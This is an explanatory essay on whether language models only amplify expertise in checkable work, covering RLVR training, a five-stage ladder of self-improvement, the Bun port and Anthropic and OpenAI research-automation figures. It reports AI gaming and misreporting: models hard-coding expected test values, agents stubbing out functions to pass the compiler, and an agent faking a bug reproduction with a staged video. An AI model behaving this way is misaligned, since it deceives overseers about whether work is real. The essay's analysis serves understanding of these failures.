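# Whether language models only multiply expertise in checkable work, and what would let them train themselves

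## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to act as assistants. Many such models now also work as agents, which run in a loop with tools and can search files, write code, run it and try again without a person involved at every step.

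People who use these systems at work disagree about what the systems are good for. One common judgement runs roughly like this. The models make people who already know their job much faster. They do so only in "deterministic" work, software above all. And nothing fundamental will change until the models can train themselves, after which things could change very fast. It sounds like a single opinion, but it contains four assertions, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next:

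- Language models multiply expertise and do not replace it.
- They do so only in deterministic work.
- Self-training is what would lift that limit.
- Once models train themselves, the trend could change quickly.

A tool multiplies expertise if its benefit grows with what its user already knows, and substitutes for expertise if it does the work for someone who lacks the knowledge. Suppose an expert completes ten units of work in a day and a novice completes one. A tool that triples each person's output raises them to thirty and three, which widens the gap. A tool that lets either of them complete twenty makes the expert's knowledge nearly irrelevant to that work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a large machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) draws much the same line between an "amplifying" and a "replacing" technology. He expects AI to amplify, and thinks his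 account of its effects will hold "unless and until" some discontinuity such as self-improving AI upsets it. He also doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, so he holds the first assertion much more firmly than the fourth.

The first two assertions are in tension. When a machine can check the result, the user needs less knowledge to judge it. A novice whose program passes a thorough set of tests has nearly as much reason to trust it as an expert has. So we would expect models to start replacing expertise in the work where they are strongest, unless the expertise that matters is in writing the tests or deciding what to build.

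The third assertion could fail in two ways. People might extend automatic checks to more kinds of work, which would push back the limit without any self-training. Or self-training might succeed without moving the limit, because it relies on the same checks. On this point, two writers in November 2026 start from similar facts but reach different conclusions. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, grants that models do best on well-scoped problems whose answers a machine can check. He argues that this is enough to automate AI research, since laboratories mostly want to know whether a new training recipe works when they try it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replies in effect that strength on checkable tasks does not imply progress in the other abilities self-improvement would need.

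On the fourth assertion, one can believe in self-training without expecting sudden change, as Lambert (2026) does in *Lossy self-improvement*. One possible outcome is the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good described in 1965. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a milder one, in which automated research only speeds up progress along familiar lines.

### What "deterministic" has to mean

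In the strict sense, work is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Payroll is deterministic because only one set of payslips is correct for a given set of hours, rates and tax rules.

Language models themselves do not behave this way. A model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next and then draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce two different programs. Operators can make the model always take the most likely token instead, but outputs can still vary, as *Why AI Won't Replace White-Collar Jobs*, an opinion piece by a builder of AI systems, points out. Graphics chips add many numbers in parallel, and because computers round their results, the order of addition can change the last digit, which is occasionally enough to change which token is most likely. But the claim is about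 the work rather than whoever does it, and human programmers' output also varies when they repeat a task.

The more serious problem is that deterministic tasks are not always easy to check. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on why some tasks suit machine learning, gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers. The task is deterministic, but checking the sum takes about as long as working it out. Some data-processing programs are similar, since following another person's code can take as long as writing one's own. A scientific script may return the same number on every run and still, as *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes, rest on an invalid assumption that no run will expose. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) cites a related result, Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given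 non-trivial property.

Checkable work, for its part, need not be deterministic. Thousands of different programs sort a list correctly, and a test accepts them all.

People who call work "deterministic" usually mean that a machine can check the result. The word may have first described the check and later the work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks ways of checking an agent's output, and labels compilation, type checking and tests "deterministic" but a second model acting as judge only "probabilistic". A checkable task is one whose result a program can mark right or wrong. Researchers call such tasks "verifiable". Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check's result closely matches real quality, and solutions can be ranked as better or worse. Andrej Karpathy,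 an AI researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes, similarly asks whether a machine can practise the task.

Three examples show how widely the idea applies. The first is a function that sorts a list of numbers. A program can test it on a thousand random lists, checking that no number in the output exceeds the next and that the output holds the same numbers as the input. The test takes less than a second, and nobody will dispute the result. But someone had to think of both conditions. A tester who forgot the second would accept a function that always returns an empty list, since an empty list is never out of order.

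Real software has many such gaps. Test suites cover only part of what people intended, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same mistaken assumptions into both. The Qwen Team found tests in its own training material that checked behaviour unrelated to the stated task, or that required the output to contain a typing error.

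The second example is designing a system, such as one for an airline's bookings. The design covers which databases to use, how to divide the work between servers, and what should keep running when one of them fails. A simulation can measure how the design copes with a million requests an hour, but not whether it will suit features nobody has asked for yet or a maintenance team half the size. A language model can still score the design against a written list of criteria. This makes the task well-specified, meaning that the goal is clear and something can score the result, even if the scoring involves judgement. Well-specified tasks are a broader class than checkable ones. The Qwen Team describes the trade-off between ways of scoring. Tests take few resources and are fairly hard to cheat, but they capture only a small part of what people want. Model judges also take few resources and capture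 more, but a strong enough model learns to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them.

The third example is a marketing plan. Its real test is sales over the following year, but competitors and the economy also change during that year, and nobody can rerun it with a different plan. The client and the agency may not even agree on whether to count revenue or reputation. Wei notes that diets, too, are quick to propose but take years to test. Parts of a marketing plan are still checkable. An agency can show two headlines to ten thousand people each and learn within days which does better. Most jobs therefore include both checkable and uncheckable work.

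Work that is hard to check can become easier to check. Preparing an answer key or a good set of tests beforehand makes every later check easy, and an industry now does this for office work. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes companies that hire an expert in, for example, cross-border leveraged buyouts to build a simulated task with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. The companies then sell the task to AI laboratories as training material.

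### How a model acquires its abilities

The way developers train a model shows why checking should matter so much. Training happens in stages and sets the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Karpathy (2025) gives the usual order of these stages in *2025 LLM Year in Review*.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in a text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*. The result, called a base model, contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues text.

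Post-training turns the model into an assistant or an agent. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers; DeepSeek-V3 had about 1.5 million of them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Training then adjusts the assistant's weights to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely.

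The newest major training stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented model, introduced the name. It kept the RLHF procedure but replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward if an answer is verified as correct and nothing otherwise. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent coding model, favors this kind of mechanical check because it has none of a reward model's noise. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, says that during 2025 RLVR used computing power that laboratories had meant for pretraining, so models stayed about the same size while their reinforcement learning runs grew much longer.

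### One step of RLVR, with numbers

A common version of the method is called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For example, the model might write 16 attempts at a coding problem that has a set of tests. The attempts differ because the model draws its tokens at random. A program then runs the tests on each attempt. If four attempts pass, each gets a reward of 1, and the twelve that fail get 0.

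The training program then compares each attempt with its group. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each attempt receives an "advantage", its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- for a pass, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- for a fail, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Four times 1.73 balances twelve times 0.58, so the group as a whole sums to zero.

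For every token in every attempt, the training program then calculates which way each weight would have to move to make that token more probable in that place. It multiplies this direction by the attempt's advantage, combines the results over all the attempts (and, in practice, over many problems at once), and shifts the weights a small distance. This makes the tokens in the four passing programs a little more likely next time and those in the twelve failures a little less likely. A cap limits how far one round can go. For example, if a token had a probability of 0.30 and the cap is 20 per cent, raising it above 0.36 brings no further benefit. The model then makes fresh attempts, and the process repeats thousands of times.

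The signal is crude. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) explains that every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a passing program is reinforced as much as the idea that made it work. The effects on useless parts tend to cancel out only over many problems.

There is also no signal when every attempt fails or every attempt passes, because the rewards are then identical. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that three popular versions of the method differ mainly in how they treat the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, for example, does not divide by it, so its values here would be +0.75 and −0.25. None of the three gets a signal from sixteen identical failures. RLVR with a plain pass-or-fail check therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which is one reason Raschka (2025),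 in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, still calls pretraining the required foundation.

The rarer a success is, the more weight it gets in training. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a passing attempt as √(fails/passes). That is √(12/4) ≈ 1.73 in the example, but √15 ≈ 3.87 if only one attempt in sixteen passes. If that attempt passed by luck or by a trick, training reinforces it as strongly as it would a sound solution. Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for, is common. Sholto Douglas, who worked on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel in 2025 that models sometimes find the unit tests and write the expected values into their code. The Qwen Team measured the problem on three versions of a benchmark of real software repairs. After the team screened out badly specified tasks and began monitoring the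 agent's behaviour during training, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

The method can achieve a great deal when the check is sound. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied it directly to the DeepSeek-V3 base model. The model had no example solutions to imitate and was rewarded only for correct answers and proper format. Its share of correct answers on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it mixed English with Chinese and did poorly at writing.

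Results from their later, multistage model are early evidence on the second assertion. Reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning raised an intermediate version's score on AIME from 59.0% to 74.0%, but its score on AlpacaEval, which measures general helpfulness, rose only from 50.1 to 55.8. The last stage added rewards from a model of human preferences, and AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6 while AIME hardly changed. So training with automatic checks mostly improved checkable work, and adding preference rewards improved the rest. However, a language model scores AlpacaEval, so a higher score there is weaker evidence of improvement than more correct answers on a test.

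### Five stages of "training itself"

In a loose sense a model in RLVR already trains itself, since it learns from its own attempts. People, however, choose the problems, write the tests, fix the settings and decide when to stop. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, complains that "recursive self-improvement" has come to cover everything from helping human researchers to a system that bootstraps itself unaided, and Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. The following ladder is an ordering made for this text, with no agreed standard behind it:

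1. The model supplies training data.
2. An agent post-trains another model towards a goal that people have set.
3. A model changes its own weights and keeps the gain.
4. A system designs and trains a full successor.
5. Each generation is better at this than the last.

Stage 1 is routine. DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 write many solutions, kept the good ones, and finetuned the model on them. If "until models can train themselves" means Stage 1, the condition was met some time ago and the period the claim covers has ended.

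At stage 2 the agent also decides which data, method and settings to use, and when to try something else. People still supply the goal and the test of success. The agent works on a model other than itself, so it can measure the result from outside and discard it if it is bad.

Stage 3 removes that safety because a model that alters its own weights may damage the abilities it uses to judge the alteration, and improving one skill can erase another. "Keeps the gain" therefore means that the improvement outlasts the session and the model keeps its earlier abilities. A system could skip this stage and build successors while its own weights stay fixed, so developers don't have to go through every stage.

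Stage 4 covers the whole process described above, including pretraining, and the experiments that decide what to build. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (June 2026) reported that no system yet did this without significant human involvement.

Stage 5 is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, which requires a system to build a successor that is better than it is at producing the next one. If the successor writes better code and proves harder theorems but is no better at building models, the system has reached only stage 4, and progress will continue at about the old pace. Wu, Xu and colleagues insist on this distinction in their late September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They find systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but no study that establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating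 self-improvement.

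## The case that models only multiply what their users know

People who think models will keep needing experts can point to how models learn and to what happens when skilled people use them. Karpathy made the best-known argument about learning, and the programmer Simon Willison has written at length about use. Their combined case is stronger than the common judgement, although Karpathy would reject one part of that case.

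### Karpathy's criterion

In November 2025 Karpathy proposed a way to tell which work neural networks will automate, in a post that Willison (2025) quoted. To automate a job with ordinary software, someone has to know the steps well enough to write them down. The developers of a neural network write down an objective instead, such as the share of images it should classify correctly, and training searches for weights that meet it. "Software 2.0 easily automates what you can verify" is his maxim, as O'Reilly, the technical publisher, quotes it. His test of whether a machine can practise a task sets three conditions on the environment:

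- It is resettable, so that a new attempt can start.
- It is efficient, so that the model can make a great many attempts.
- It is rewardable, meaning that some automatic process can score each attempt.

RLVR depends on the same three conditions. Repairing a bug meets them all, because a computer can restore the broken code in moments, run hundreds of attempts in parallel and test each one. In a merger negotiation, the other side remembers the first offer, a deal takes months, and the parties may never agree on who did well, so none of the conditions holds. Companies that sell simulated buyouts to AI laboratories are trying to supply the missing conditions artificially.

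In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach summarises an April 2026 talk in which Karpathy uses verifiability to predict what will be automated next. On this account, work that is hard to check will be automated later. Citing Karpathy for the claim that models work "only" in deterministic fields therefore mistakes a forecast about the order of automation for one about its permanent limits.

In a post that Willison quoted in April 2026, he attributes the rapid progress in coding both to the automatic rewards and to the laboratories' focus on a field that is worth a lot to businesses. So some of the gap between code and, for example, legal drafting may come from where laboratories have put their effort, though we can't tell how much from the size of the gap.

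### What experienced users say they add

Karpathy's criterion covers what a model can learn but not who benefits from using it. Willison (2025) argues in *Vibe engineering* that "AI tools amplify existing expertise". In "vibe coding", a person describes a program and accepts the result if it seems to work. But software that other people depend on needs someone to compare approaches, choose an architecture, define success and review the code. Willison lists a dozen practices and skills that help people get more out of agents, nearly all of which senior engineers already use. The first is automated testing. With a good set of tests, an agent can keep revising its code until it passes, but without one it may say its code works when it never ran it.

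Agents improved a great deal over the following year, but Willison's answer stayed much the same. In *Lenny's Podcast* (2026), he says that typing out code is the only engineering skill now fading, and that his other skills let him operate agents so fast. He has trouble imagining a non-specialist producing software that is good for other people to use. He makes an exception for personal use, so even on his account a model can stand in for a programmer when the person asking is the only user. But in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), he reports with some alarm that vibe coding and agentic engineering have started to converge in his own work.

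Expertise also helps people catch errors. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Luu describes asking an agent which change to a program had introduced a bug in its user interface. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and said a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for proof and got a video in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. He was still suspicious and tried both versions by hand. The agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. A less suspicious user would probably have accepted the video. But Luu also says he has seen a workflow with heavy testing and no human review produce much better software than any workflow that relied on review. This suggests that his expertise matters most in deciding how to test.

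Goedecke, in *LLMs reward expertise*, goes further and calls knowledge of the subject the most important skill in prompting. His example is a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT about a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials. Tao writes short messages, objects when an answer looks more complicated than it should be, and almost never follows the model's advice about where to go next. Goedecke says he could not reach the same result even with unlimited use of the model. Mathematics is a good test because proofs are about as checkable as work can be, yet Tao still contributed a sense of which question to ask next, which a proof checker can't provide.

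All of these people are experts vouching for the value of expertise. None of them compared their results with a novice's on the same task, which is the kind of comparison productivity studies are meant to provide.

The labour economist David Autor and Neil Thompson give a more general account, in which automation can raise or lower the value of expertise. If automation takes over the easier tasks in an occupation, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and their pay tends to rise. If it takes over the harder tasks, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall. If Willison is right, programming is an example of the first case, with typing as the easy part. Someone who has good ideas for software but could never write code might see it as an example of the second.

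### The port of Bun

The best example for this view is Jarred Sumner's translation of Bun from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner first wrote it in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that a small team would need a full year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig. He did it in 11 days in May 2026, using about 50 agent workflows and a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

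Sumner first spent about three hours with the model working out how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, notes that the resulting 600-line guide makes sense to an expert in Rust. Sumner then had agents work out how long each piece of memory had to last, read the results himself, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. On each task, one copy wrote the code, two looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections.

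None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a work queue. They had been asked to make everything compile, so they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, a form of reward hacking with the compiler as the measure. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

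The existing tests could check how the program behaved, which the compiler could not. The Bun team had written them in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both the old version and the new one. For one version of Linux, Bun reports 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 assertions, each of which checks that some piece of the program behaves as it should. Two days after the first complete run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on every platform, and he checked by hand that the tests were running. The agents had not skipped or deleted any. The tests showed the agents what remained to fix and gave Sumner grounds for accepting more than a million new lines, many of which he had read, but surely not all.

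They did not catch every fault, and the port introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults that the old version did not have. One came from a check that looks similar in the two languages. Zig always runs the code inside the check, but Rust removes the check and that code from the version users receive. The program needed that code, so it worked properly for its developers and failed for some of its users. Another regression came from a placeholder that lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit.

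Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, so the model would have cut engineers' time roughly a hundredfold. Its work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. These figures call for some caution. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model and bought Bun in December 2025. Nobody did the port by hand for comparison, and the figures leave out the repairs and security reviews that followed the merge. But Willison confirmed that the port is real by finding the names of 563 Rust files from Bun in the installed program of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

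Gergely says that others who want to repeat the port would need an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests and a willingness to spend a lot on the model. The port had all three, so we cannot tell from it how much each one mattered. Nobody gave the same tests and budget to a competent programmer who had never seen Bun. That person might have got stuck at the empty stand-ins or finished in a month.

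### What checking costs

A small model can separate the user's expertise from the tests. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a task takes a person T hours alone, that checking a language model's attempt takes c hours, and that the attempt is right with probability p. If it is wrong, the person does the whole task alone after all. Delegating then takes, on average,

c + (1 − p)T hours,

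and the gain in speed is T / (c + (1 − p)T), which is the same as 1 / (c/T + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 0.6. An expert needs 10 hours to do the task and 1 hour to check an attempt, so delegating takes 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 hours and the expert works twice as fast. A novice needs 40 hours to do the task and 20 to check an attempt, because checking means first learning what a good answer looks like. Delegating takes the novice 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 36 hours, which is only about 1.1 times as fast. The second form of the formula shows that the speedup depends only on p and c/T, the time to check as a share of the time to do the whole task. That share is a tenth for the expert and a half for the novice.

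An automatic test would do the checking in 0.1 hours for either of them. The table also includes a much better language model, with p = 0.99.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Checking by hand, p = 0.6 | 5 hours (2 times faster) | 36 hours (1.1 times) |
| Automatic check, p = 0.6 | 4.1 hours (2.4 times) | 16.1 hours (2.5 times) |
| Checking by hand, p = 0.99 | 1.1 hours (9.1 times) | 20.4 hours (2 times) |
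| Automatic check, p = 0.99 | 0.2 hours (50 times) | 0.5 hours (80 times) |

With automatic checks, the novice gains about as much as the expert, if not more. Experts gain more than novices where people must check the work by hand, but the claim says models cannot do that work, so its two halves do not fit together.

Even with equal gains, the expert still finishes about four times sooner at p = 0.6, because each person has to do the task alone whenever the model fails. As models improve to p = 0.99, the expert's lead grows to more than 18 times if people check the output by hand, but shrinks to 2.5 times if a machine checks it. Better models could therefore make expertise more valuable in work that people have to check and less valuable in work that machines can check.

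Willison and Goedecke have a good reply, which is that p varies from user to user. If an expert's instructions raise p to 0.8 while the novice's stays at 0.6, the expert gains a factor of 4.8 and the novice a factor of 2.5, even with automatic checks. The formula also assumes that the check never errs, which Bun's 19 regressions contradict, and it leaves out the work of writing the tests. Someone without tests must write them or have a model do it, and then know whether they cover what matters. So the view is strongest as a claim about specifying work and designing checks, and it would weaken if models learned to do those things for people who cannot.

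### From gradable tasks to self-improvement

Someone also has to supply the check when the task is to improve a language model, and Salvaggio centres his November 2026 argument on this point. He is responding to a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed most of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores to AI assistance. He argues that a benchmark can contain only problems that fit on a test, and that laboratories use RLVR to train models on problems of that kind, so we should expect scores to rise whether or not a model's other abilities improve. He accepts that the gains are real and that code is checkable, but not that the gains show a system could keep improving itself.

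He also argues that agents working together tend to converge on the same tasks, because they are often copies of one trained model. He compares a closed loop of them to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. A system that improves itself needs a source for its signal of success and a way to change that signal when it stops being useful. In the Bun port, people provided both. The team had written the tests, and Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions when the agents began to write empty functions. A system working alone would have to recognise when its own signal had stopped tracking the goal.

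Salvaggio's first argument shows that one inference fails, but it doesn't show that models lack the abilities he says are missing. He acknowledges that METR did not say which kinds of tests it used, so he is also inferring that they were graded automatically. His evidence that the abilities are missing comes from case studies in which agents handled the engineering of research projects but did not abandon approaches that had plainly failed. The comparison with a microphone is less convincing, because an agent that trains a model and then measures it learns something new from each experiment, though only about the question it chose to test.

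## The case that models have begun to build their successors

Salvaggio was responding to an argument based on benchmark scores. Anthropic and OpenAI also cite records of which tasks their researchers hand over to models and how often the models succeed. These records are more direct evidence about self-improvement because they cover the work of building the next model, but outsiders can't easily check them.

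Whether models have begun to build their successors depends partly on the definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and they write that "we are not there yet". OpenAI published its figures in two parts, both titled *Research acceleration*, in September and November 2026. The second defines RSI as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". By that definition, the process began as soon as agents saved researchers any time. But OpenAI agrees with Anthropic about full autonomy, and Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as writing that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today".

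### What Anthropic counts

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The 80% figure is based on lines merged to production that Anthropic's records can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the records have gaps and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

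Engineers are also merging more code. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many as in 2024. Anthropic says that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If output is eight times what it was and Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. So Claude's share is mostly code that nobody would have written before, and the gain in productivity depends on how useful that code is. Some of it was clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

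Anthropic also tests every model it releases on the same task. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

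The speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and the code a laboratory uses for its largest training runs presumably contains much less, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the number as a real-world speedup and prefers to compare one model with another, or with the human researcher, on the same starting code. That comparison shows a large improvement in under a year, but on a task with a fixed goal, an automatic check and a precise score, where we would expect improvement under Karpathy's criterion.

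Anthropic's records of ordinary work cover less well-defined problems. On the most open-ended tasks that its staff give to Claude Code, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. But a second copy of Claude decides which sessions count as successes, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month.

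### What OpenAI counts

In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that these qualifications matter a lot, because someone has already defined the task, a person directs the work, and the task takes days, not months. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would also work under human supervision.

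OpenAI's evidence includes how long its agents run. By mid-August its research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour. By October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, about 11 times as much as in May. An agent-workday measures running time, so eight hours spent on a mistake count as much as eight hours spent solving a problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* takes the August figure to show how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

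Success rates are more informative. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have taken. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably excluded some of the work that is hardest to check.

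The November figures measure how often agents finished tasks on their own. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The last result is a little surprising, since programmers can test such code automatically for both speed and correct output, but a task that a machine can check evidently isn't always easy.

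According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that some of the rise in the success rate may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If they learn which tasks agents handle well and delegate more of those, the success rate rises even when the model stays the same. Changes in delegation could also lower the rate, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder problems.

### The "High" rating for self-improvement

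OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report dated 17 November, covers two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its conclusion that Astra meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol does not. OpenAI had never before released a model at this level, which lies below "Critical" in the framework that it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. The card lists five tests for this category:

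- Find out why an OpenAI research experiment failed, given its code and logs.
- Write a small program that performs a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip, with the same output.
- Reduce the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set accuracy.
- Improve an already-trained language model at a specified task through further training, with limited time and computing power.
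- Train a model on data from a machine-learning competition and predict examples it has not seen.

These are real parts of an AI researcher's job, and a model that did badly at them could hardly build a successor. But someone else chose the goal in every one, and a program can score most of them. The rating is therefore weak evidence of whether Astra could decide which model to build or which experiment to run. Thezvi thinks the tests are too few to give a great picture, but good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience using the model internally.

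### From faster work to a loop

Anthropic argues that all this adds up to a loop, even if models never have brilliant ideas. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design current language models share, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Models now do much of this work. A better model does more of it, so people can build the next model sooner, and that one helps them even more. Favaro and Clark call this a conservative reading, since progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions. On their less conservative reading, Claude gets better at that too.

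Faster work may not bring equally faster progress. Favaro and Clark raise this problem themselves, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If coding takes half the time of a research project and agents make it eight times as fast, the whole project runs 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Anthropic already has this problem, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of activity.

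OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since records began in January 2025. They were using agents more, but they also had more computing power, and the count of experiments doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase.

A better test is whether the models themselves are improving faster. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's own estimate, based on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By that estimate, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, though the two versions of the index may not be strictly comparable.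 The agents' running time grew elevenfold in five months, so activity has so far increased far more than the rate of progress. This comparison may understate the agents' contribution, because work they did in October may only show up in models released in 2027.

Each company also chose what to measure. Anthropic counts merged lines and sessions that needed no correction, while OpenAI counts agents' running time and finished tasks, so nobody can tell from these figures which company has automated more of its research. Their staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In an Anthropic poll of 130 researchers in March 2026, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower. METR (2026) had found problems with the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey. In OpenAI's poll, as Infobae reports,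 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help plus a 2024 model. They clearly value the new model, but the poll didn't measure how much it speeds up research.

Public benchmarks point in the same direction as the companies' figures, which is one reason not to dismiss the figures as marketing. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Another reason is that the companies also publish substantial evidence against the most dramatic reading. OpenAI found that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write, and says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Anthropic reports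 large gaps in Claude's judgement when it has to choose goals.

### Where the evidence falls on the five stages

Most of the figures describe agents helping with a project that people run. That is more than supplying training data (stage 1) but less than building a full successor (stage 4), which is what Anthropic means by recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's test of further training on an existing model is a small version of stage 2. Speeding up training code is one part of stage 4, and a laboratory could automate many such parts while people still decided how they fit together. None of these measurements involves a model that changes its own weights, as stage 3 requires.

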